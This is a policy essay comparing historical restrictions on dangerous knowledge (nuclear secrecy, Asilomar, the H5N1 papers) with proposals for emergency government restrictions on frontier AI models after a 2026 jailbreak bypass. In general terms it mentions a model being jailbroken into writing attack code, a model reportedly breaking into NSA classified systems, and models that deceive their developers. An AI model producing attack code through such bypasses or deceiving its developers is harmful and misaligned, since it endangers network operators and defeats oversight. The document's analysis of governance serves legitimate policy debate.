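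In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a freelance writer who had never had access to classified papers. He had read published sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed scientists. He wanted to show that secrecy prevented public debate about nuclear weapons but did not keep the facts from other governments.

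The government asked a federal court to block the article. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March after hearing both sides, then replaced it later that month with a preliminary injunction that would stand until a trial (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). He doubted that readers could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He said that a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time, *A judge uses "prior restraint"*).

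That comparison favours the government in almost any case where officials can describe a catastrophe, because it sets the worst result of one mistake against the ordinary result of the other and ignores how likely either is. The magazine disputed the likelihood of catastrophe. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, sets out the magazine's argument that the article's three main concepts were already public, so the injunction could not keep them from other countries. Researchers had found government reports with relevant details on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Warren refused to lift the injunction.

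The case ended because other people published the information. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator that contained much of the same information. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September, three days after a federal appeals court had heard the magazine's case. The government dropped its lawsuit the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, a page in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law.

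The injunction had kept the article out of print for just over six months. No appeals court decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own conclusions as born secret, and Warren's opinion doesn't bind other judges. But Congress didn't change the definition. Under current law (Counsel Stack, *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*), information in this category stays restricted until the government decides that people can publish it "without undue risk".

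Officials have rarely tested how far this power reaches. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified a laser-based uranium enrichment method that an Australian company had developed privately. It is the only known case in which the department has classified privately generated information under the Act. The company cooperated, so again no court had to rule.

### A moratorium among scientists

In 1973 biologists in California showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of their colleagues worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. Nobody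 could enforce the request, but no violations are known.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Many participants disliked the idea of rules, but some reportedly changed their minds when lawyers warned them that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill. The group agreed to let most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

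The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Each experiment needed a combination of physical and biological containment:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks like those used for the deadliest diseases.
- **Biological containment** ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, to EK3. From EK2 upwards, researchers had to use a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the new DNA alive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains also had to pass tests in animals.

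Putting monkey DNA into *E. coli* required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. The guidelines also prohibited six types of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

NIH could penalize researchers who broke these rules only by withdrawing their grants. It also made each university set up a committee to check its researchers' work. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines.

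### How NIH relaxed its guidelines

NIH had based the containment levels largely on guesses, and researchers soon began to test them. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA scientists added to it. In 1979 a government team reported on an experiment with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The team put the virus's DNA into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

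NIH loosened the guidelines in January 1979 and again a year later, when it moved most experiments with this strain to P1. In less than four years, work that had required one of the most secure laboratories in the country could be done at an ordinary bench. But in 1982, an NIH advisory committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary.

NIH could make these changes by consulting its advisers and publishing a notice. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research, but none passed. If one had, scientists might have needed another Act of Congress to relax the rules, as satellite manufacturers did.

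The parts of the guidelines that burdened researchers least have lasted longest. The four levels of physical containment survive as "biosafety levels" 1 to 4, and the university committees still approve experiments. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines altogether. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover natural disease-causing microbes and toxins as well as altered organisms, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It would still work through funding, applying to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project.

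The draft rules would give the committees more authority, according to NIH's comparison with the existing ones (2026). The committees now need NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project. Under the draft, they could decide this themselves for less dangerous microbes, and could let one member approve some routine work. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October, and the existing guidelines apply until NIH finishes the replacement.

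### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams funded by the US government made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but they had caught it from birds, not from each other.

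The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing them without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request unprecedented in scientific research. The journals were free to refuse. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, about 40 flu researchers began a voluntary pause in such experiments in January 2012 that was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

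At the end of March the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and hearing more about their value for monitoring natural outbreaks. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The day before, the White House had issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", which required government agencies to review the research they funded for these dangers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) places the policy in the middle of the international argument.

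The Dutch government also said that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European rules restrict exports of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Dutch officials regarded the licence as the only instrument they had, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. At first Fouchier refused to apply, saying "we are convinced we do not need one", as reported in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The European rules exempt basic research, and he considered his work basic. But he risked up to six years in prison, so he applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012).

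Erasmus then asked a court to rule that researchers don't need a licence to publish. The court decided for the government in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that future studies of this kind would also need a permit. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court annulled that decision. It held that Erasmus had no case because it had applied for and received the licence. It did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper.

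The annulment changed little in practice. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on science and security, says in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that scientists and their lawyers still believed they had to ask for permission. Anyone who wanted a court ruling would have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one. In October 2015 the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that the judgment left the licensing system intact (Ziengs and Schippers, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, 2015). Researchers still had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing.

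The Dutch case is the closest match to the June directive among the older cases. Officials with no suitable law used export controls on knowledge, and the target complied under threat of punishment, which helped to prevent a ruling. The Dutch demand set a precedent in practice that lasted longer than the only judgment in its favour. But the licence delayed publication by only a few weeks and did not stop anyone from reading the paper afterwards.

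### American policy on risky pathogens since 2014

In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments, often called "gain-of-function" research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Because American money supported work abroad, the new conditions also affected flu research in the Netherlands. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for projects that might create a pandemic virus, but few projects ever went through it.

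Many people suspected that Covid-19 had begun with a laboratory accident, and pressure grew for stricter rules. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

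The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of any of seven effects on a microbe or its victims, if the experiments could also seriously harm society. One effect is "increasing the stability, transmissibility, or ability to disseminate the biological agent". Experiments that only might have one of these effects can still get funding after an independent body reviews them. The March 2012 policy listed almost the same seven effects in almost the same words. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, traces most of the seven effects to a 2004 National Academies report.

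| | Policy of March 2012 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of concern | Seven | Almost the same seven |
| Microbes and toxins covered | 15 on a list | Any that can cause harm |
| Consequence | Review and a plan to reduce the risk | No federal funding |
| Maximum loss of funding for violations | Not specified | Five years without life-science grants |

The list is a template precedent, and it shows how a definition can outlive its original purpose. In 2012 the list was meant to pick out experiments for a closer look, so it could be broad. The government now uses the same words to decide what it won't fund. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the result "a single, clear standard". The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter oversight, thinks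 it could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Huxiu reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires flagged projects to wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the independent review body. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance is due by either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

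Fifty years after NIH wrote its first guidelines, the government still relies mainly on research grants to enforce its rules, with no general law behind them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules mostly don't reach privately funded research, except on a list of especially dangerous microbes and toxins. According to the 2026 policy itself, stopping all such work would require a new statute, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that a group of agencies will explore one.

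### Why some rules outlasted others

| Early rule | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' moratorium | 1974–1975 | 7 months |
| Strict containment for most *E. coli* experiments | 1976–1980 | Under 4 years |
| Pause on gain-of-function funding | 2014–2017 | 3 years |
| Ban on privately owned nuclear power stations | 1946–1954 | 8 years |
| Ban on sharing weapon designs with Britain | 1946–1958 | 12 years |
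| List of seven dangerous effects | 2012–present | 14 years |
| University safety committees | 1976–present | 50 years |
| Restricted data | 1946–present | 80 years |

The bans that ended soonest stopped an organised group from doing something it badly wanted to do. Electrical companies, the British government and molecular biologists all had influence with the people who could change the rules. The rules on restricted data have no comparable opponents. Few people want to publish bomb designs, and no politician gains much by defending those who do. The government also gradually releases old secrets, which gives reactor engineers and historians less reason to oppose the definition of restricted data.

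A simpler explanation for much of this difference is that hydrogen bombs stayed dangerous, while altered *E. coli* turned out to be mostly harmless. Congress might well have kept nuclear secrets under any system. But danger alone doesn't explain why the rule covers ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. Details of nerve agents or deadly viruses could also help someone kill many people, and Congress has never made them born secret. It made that choice only for atomic energy, in the first year after Hiroshima, and has not had to make it again. This history is better evidence of path dependence than the rule's age is.

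### Is software too different from uranium?

A nuclear bomb needs material that is rare and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a weapon. A model's weights are much harder to keep track of. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so nobody can detect the theft by taking inventory.

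This objection is right about weights, but it applies less to some other ways of restricting AI. Advanced chips come from a few factories and fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so governments can count them much as they count reactors. A model on its developer's own servers is also easy to locate. Nuclear licensing is therefore a reasonable comparison for data centres and hosted models, but a poor one for weights that have leaked or that a developer has published.

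The history of nuclear secrecy is more relevant to model weights, and it is discouraging. With help from spies inside the wartime project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Congress created the category of restricted data. Even a reader who understood Morland's article in *The Progressive* still needed plutonium, enriched uranium and an industry to process them. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run it, so secrecy about weights would have to work better than nuclear secrecy did.

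### Did Asilomar work only because it governed researchers?

The biologists at Asilomar mostly worked at universities and depended on public grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw their funding. Frontier developers are companies that get money from customers and investors. Anthropic's Defense Department contract was tiny compared with its revenue, so a threat to withdraw government money would not have had the same effect.

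The scientists also had little to lose by waiting. Genentech, the first major company to use the new methods, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the meeting. Researchers lost some time and perhaps a discovery during the seven-month pause, whereas Anthropic lost sales of a leading product as soon as it switched off Fable 5. The biologists could check their fears with fairly cheap experiments on mice. AI developers can test a model in a laboratory, but they have a harder time finding out how millions of users and attackers will behave.

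But many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, since ignoring the accepted standard would have weakened their position if an accident led to a lawsuit. Some local governments made the guidelines compulsory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study them. In 1977 it passed an ordinance requiring laboratories in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge. Biogen opened laboratories there in the early 1980s, reportedly in part because the city had already settled its rules while other towns were still debating theirs.

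## What should a process for emergency restrictions contain?

Cambridge passed an ordinance on genetic engineering the year after it halted the riskier experiments. Almost six months after the June directive, the United States still has no published procedure for restricting a frontier model in an emergency. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had shown it was able and willing to stop a model. But nobody had settled who should decide, what evidence should be enough, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

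### How much power should officials have?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, wants officials to be able to act at once with powers they already have. In an October interview he said export controls were an appropriate way to keep uncooperative AI companies in line. He said that Anthropic was under such controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". In November he warned against "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

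The best argument for this view is that an attack can be over before a hearing begins. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee in June that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* quotes him and adds that experts later qualified the claim. Even a much weaker version of the claim would be a reason to let someone act over a weekend.

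But Michael's argument also applies outside emergencies. A company can be uncooperative without being dangerous, and a power that officials justify by its speed could become a way to discipline companies that argue with them. His interview is also the clearest sign so far that a senior official sees the June directive as something to repeat, although he doesn't run the Commerce Department, which would have to send the letter.

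Anthropic wants the government to be able to block models, but under a new law. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic called for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which must pass safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal, published at about the same time, does not let the evaluator block a release.

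The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, offers legislators several options. Under one, an agency could act only if a developer had failed to publish the required safety reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's own assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to ask a court to impose any penalty or restriction, although in an imminent emergency it could impose a provisional one that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

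These limits would make it hard to punish a company for its opinions. They would also make it hard to respond to a new bypass, because the grounds for action depend on documents that developers and evaluators write at a model's release or every six months. For example, someone found the Fable 5 bypass within three days of launch.

Writers at the Cato Institute worry more about the government than about the models. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026), Kevin Frazier tests the June directive against four rule-of-law principles. People should be able to know the rules, and know them before they act. Officials should act only where they have clear authority, and they should treat similar cases alike. He argues that the directive failed all four. For example, no developer had expected it, and other companies with strong cyber models received no letter.

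His colleague Juan Londoño compares the government's informal reviews with drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He dislikes FDA-style approval and says the agency has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. But in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that the informal system may be worse, because a formal regulator has to give technical reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. He thinks the danger of retaliation is greatest for a product that people use to express themselves. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic supports this concern, though the D.C. Circuit disagreed in the parallel case. After the November elections, Londoño argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto could push Democrats towards a light-touch law.

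Others would rather have no emergency power at all. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, notes that "no government mandate was needed to address Mythos", since Anthropic found the danger in its own tests and chose to limit access. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner similarly argues for voluntary government testing as an "early alert system". Developers know their models best and can change them within minutes, and a voluntary system doesn't require defining "dangerous" in a statute that may soon be out of date.

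Voluntary cooperation worked in April because Anthropic was willing to hold back a valuable product, but Warner told the Senate committee that the next chief executive might be "less ethical". Voluntary cooperation also leaves outsiders with nothing to check. A nonprofit watchdog has sued the administration for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

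Anthropic and both Cato writers want Congress to act, for different reasons. A law they could all accept would probably have to let officials move quickly and then require them to justify their decisions soon afterwards.

### Who makes the finding, and what must it say?

After Fable 5 returned, the Atlantic Council published the most detailed proposal for such a law. The Commerce Department's testing centre would examine a model, and BIS could restrict it only after the centre made a written finding against it. CISA would supply information about threats.

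Separating the tester from the enforcer makes it harder for an official to choose a penalty first and look for reasons later. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. But the separation would be weaker than it looks, because the testing centre and BIS both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The Atlantic Council says the centre is also short of money and has no confirmed director. Congress could strengthen the arrangement by giving the centre's director a fixed term or requiring the centre to publish its finding even when the Secretary disagrees.

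The finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm". Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met this high bar, since nobody has publicly identified a victim of the bypass. But the word "ongoing" seems to require officials to wait until an attack has begun, whereas the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" would let them act on a warning. Whichever test Congress chose, the finding should also cover what the model adds to tools that attackers already have, because that was the main technical dispute in June.

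### Should the criteria be public?

Companies can plan for restrictions only if they know what standard the government will apply. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review and the level of severity that separates "a patchable bug from a national-security emergency", though it accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified.

If the government publishes its criteria for acting, a developer could train a model to score just under a threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might give attackers ideas. The government could limit these risks by announcing, for example, that it will act if a model can break into a well-defended network without expert help, while keeping the test networks secret.

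The process should also set criteria for exemptions, so that users who are not exempted can find out why. The executive order of 2 June has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

### Notice and scope

A short notice period can make a restriction broader than officials ordered. This happened in June, when Anthropic had no time to separate foreign users from American ones. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to set a notice period but doesn't suggest a length. Giving a developer private notice has little downside if the developer uses the time to block the reported technique, and the notice can be kept from attackers.

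An order could block one use of a model, one group of users, or all users. Blocking one use is the least disruptive. For example, a developer could set its filters to refuse all requests to analyse software but still answer translation and medical questions. This relies on the filters, though, and a bypass is evidence that they have failed, so officials would have to test the narrower block before trusting it.

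Restricting a group requires identifying its members. A list of a hundred approved institutions is workable, as the June exemption showed, but a restriction on "all foreign nationals" was not. Shutting the model down for everyone avoids this problem but also takes it away from the network defenders who use it. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard. In June, that might have meant restricting several companies' models or none.

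### Duration, appeal and Congress

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This limit would not have shortened the June controls, but Anthropic's customers would have known the date by which the government had to produce more evidence. The evidence requirement matters because presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades by publishing a short notice. Anthropic's version is stricter in one respect, since a court, rather than the official who issued the order, would decide whether it continued.

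The Atlantic Council wants a way to appeal or narrow an order but doesn't say who would decide the appeal or by when. A slow appeal would do little for a company that faces heavy fines in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Over 30 days, those fines could reach $600 million.

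Finally, the written finding would have to reach the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council borrowed this requirement from the laws on sanctions and foreign investment. The committees could not lift the order, and the history of computer export controls suggests that officials sometimes send Congress incomplete reports and go ahead anyway. But four House members were still asking for the factual basis of the June directive six days after it took effect. Under this rule, the committees would have received that information, or known it was missing, by the end of the first weekend.

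### How regulators ground an aircraft or suspend a drug

American regulators already have emergency powers over products that millions of people use. On Friday 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in four steps:

1. The next day it found an unsafe condition that was likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design.
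2. It issued an emergency directive, which took effect without the usual public comment and grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel.
3. On 24 January, after reviewing data from trial inspections, it approved detailed instructions for inspection and repair.
4. Each aircraft could fly again once it had passed.

The grounding had lasted eighteen days, as long as the June controls, when the FAA approved a way to end it. But the FAA named the defect publicly, let other 737s keep flying, and told airlines exactly what they had to do. Airlines could also have challenged the grounding in a federal appeals court.

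The power to suspend a drug is closer to what Michael wants, because one person can use it immediately. Under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Health Secretary may suspend a drug's approval if the Secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must make this decision personally, notify the manufacturer promptly and offer it an expedited hearing. In 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin under this power. Phenformin was a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, because stopping a medicine overnight can also do harm.

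| | Aviation directive | Drug suspension | Atlantic Council proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the danger | FAA | Health Secretary, in person | Commerce Department's testing centre |
| What they must find | An unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | Imminent hazard to public health | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Advance notice | None needed in an emergency | None needed | Yes, but no set length |
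| How it ends | The aircraft passes inspection | A hearing decides | It expires after 30 days unless renewed |
| Challenge | Federal appeals court | Expedited hearing, then the courts | An appeal, with no details |

The existing powers for aircraft and drugs both let the same authority find the danger and issue the order, so the Atlantic Council's separation of those two steps is stricter. Both powers also let officials act before more people are hurt, without proving that harm is continuing.

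The aviation example depends on a reliable inspection, and AI has no equivalent yet. A mechanic can check whether the bolts are in place, but a tester who fails to bypass a model's safeguards in a week learns only that they held for that week. An order restricting a model should therefore name a test the developer can pass, such as blocking the reported technique and close variants of it, rather than demand proof that no bypass exists.

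### A bypass reported on a Friday

Suppose Congress has enacted the Atlantic Council's proposal, and researchers at a cloud company find that phrasing requests a certain way gets a popular model to write working attack code. The proposal sets only the 48-hour and 30-day limits in this timetable. The other times are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3 pm | Researchers | Send the bypass to the developer and the testing centre |
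| Friday night | Developer | Tightens its filters and searches its records for earlier use of the technique |
| Saturday | CISA | Asks network operators about matching attacks |
| Saturday and Sunday | Testing centre | Reproduces the bypass and tries the same tasks on rival models |
| Sunday, 6 pm | Testing centre | Signs a finding of broad, ongoing harm, or declines to |
| Sunday, 6 pm | BIS | If there is a finding, sends an order with 12 hours' notice, stating its scope and the test for lifting it |
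| Monday, 6 am | Developer | Applies the restriction |
| Tuesday, 6 pm | BIS | Must have sent the finding to the four committees |
| 30 days after Monday | BIS | Renews the order with new evidence or lets it lapse |

The process takes 63 hours from the first report to the restriction. If attackers already have the technique, the developer's new filters are the only defense that weekend. The process is too slow for the case that worries Michael most, though a developer that cooperates on Friday night would make up for much of the delay.

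The process could also stall on Sunday evening if the testing centre confirms the bypass but CISA has found no attacks. BIS couldn't act then, however alarming the test results, because there would be no ongoing harm. Congress could fix this by letting one named official order a hold of perhaps 72 hours after stating the suspected danger in writing. The hold would end automatically unless the testing centre made its finding in that time. Officials could then act on Friday night, and an order based on a mistaken phone call would expire by Monday night.

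Impatient officials might ignore the process and send another is-informed letter. The Atlantic Council admits that a statute "cannot stop a future administration from acting differently", but a court could enforce it. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making its own procedure the only lawful one in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

Informal pressure is harder to prevent. On Friday night an official could phone the developer and ask it to switch the model off, and the developer might agree in order to avoid an order. There would then be no finding, no expiry date and no report to Congress. The White House limited the release of GPT-5.6 with a request like this. To cover such cases, the law would have to require officials to record any request to restrict a model and send the record to the same committees.

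None of this would help if the model's weights were public, because BIS would have no developer who could carry out its order.

### Will developers disclose less?

A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model may hesitate to tell an agency whose finding could take the product off the market. The Atlantic Council raises this problem and recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer, so that companies that report flaws are no more exposed than those that don't. The testing centre would need to run its own tests and accept reports from outsiders, as the government did in June with a report from Amazon. But a business partner might stay quiet to protect its sales, and a rival might exaggerate a flaw.

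Another reply is to make disclosure compulsory. Anthropic's framework would fine developers that fail to report serious incidents, forbid misleading statements and protect employees who speak up. Reports would be exempt from public-records laws, so developers wouldn't have to fear bad publicity, though they could still fear that a report would lead to an order. The Super Intelligence Force has relied on warnings so far. In October it told developers to report incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Another of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, has said that the government isn't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies' assurances.

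Aviation takes a gentler approach. Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. AI law could similarly waive fines for a developer that promptly reports a flaw. This would be a weaker incentive than it is for pilots, because a developer with billions in revenue probably fears a shutdown more than a fine. Guaranteeing developers time to repair the flaws they report before a shutdown, for example 48 hours, would be a stronger incentive. The guarantee wouldn't apply if attackers were already using the flaw.

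Compulsory reporting also depends on how the law defines an incident. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, injuries caused by loss of control, and models that deceive their developers. It does not list bypasses like the one in June, which had hurt nobody, although Anthropic separately promised on 30 June to tell the government about significant bypasses.
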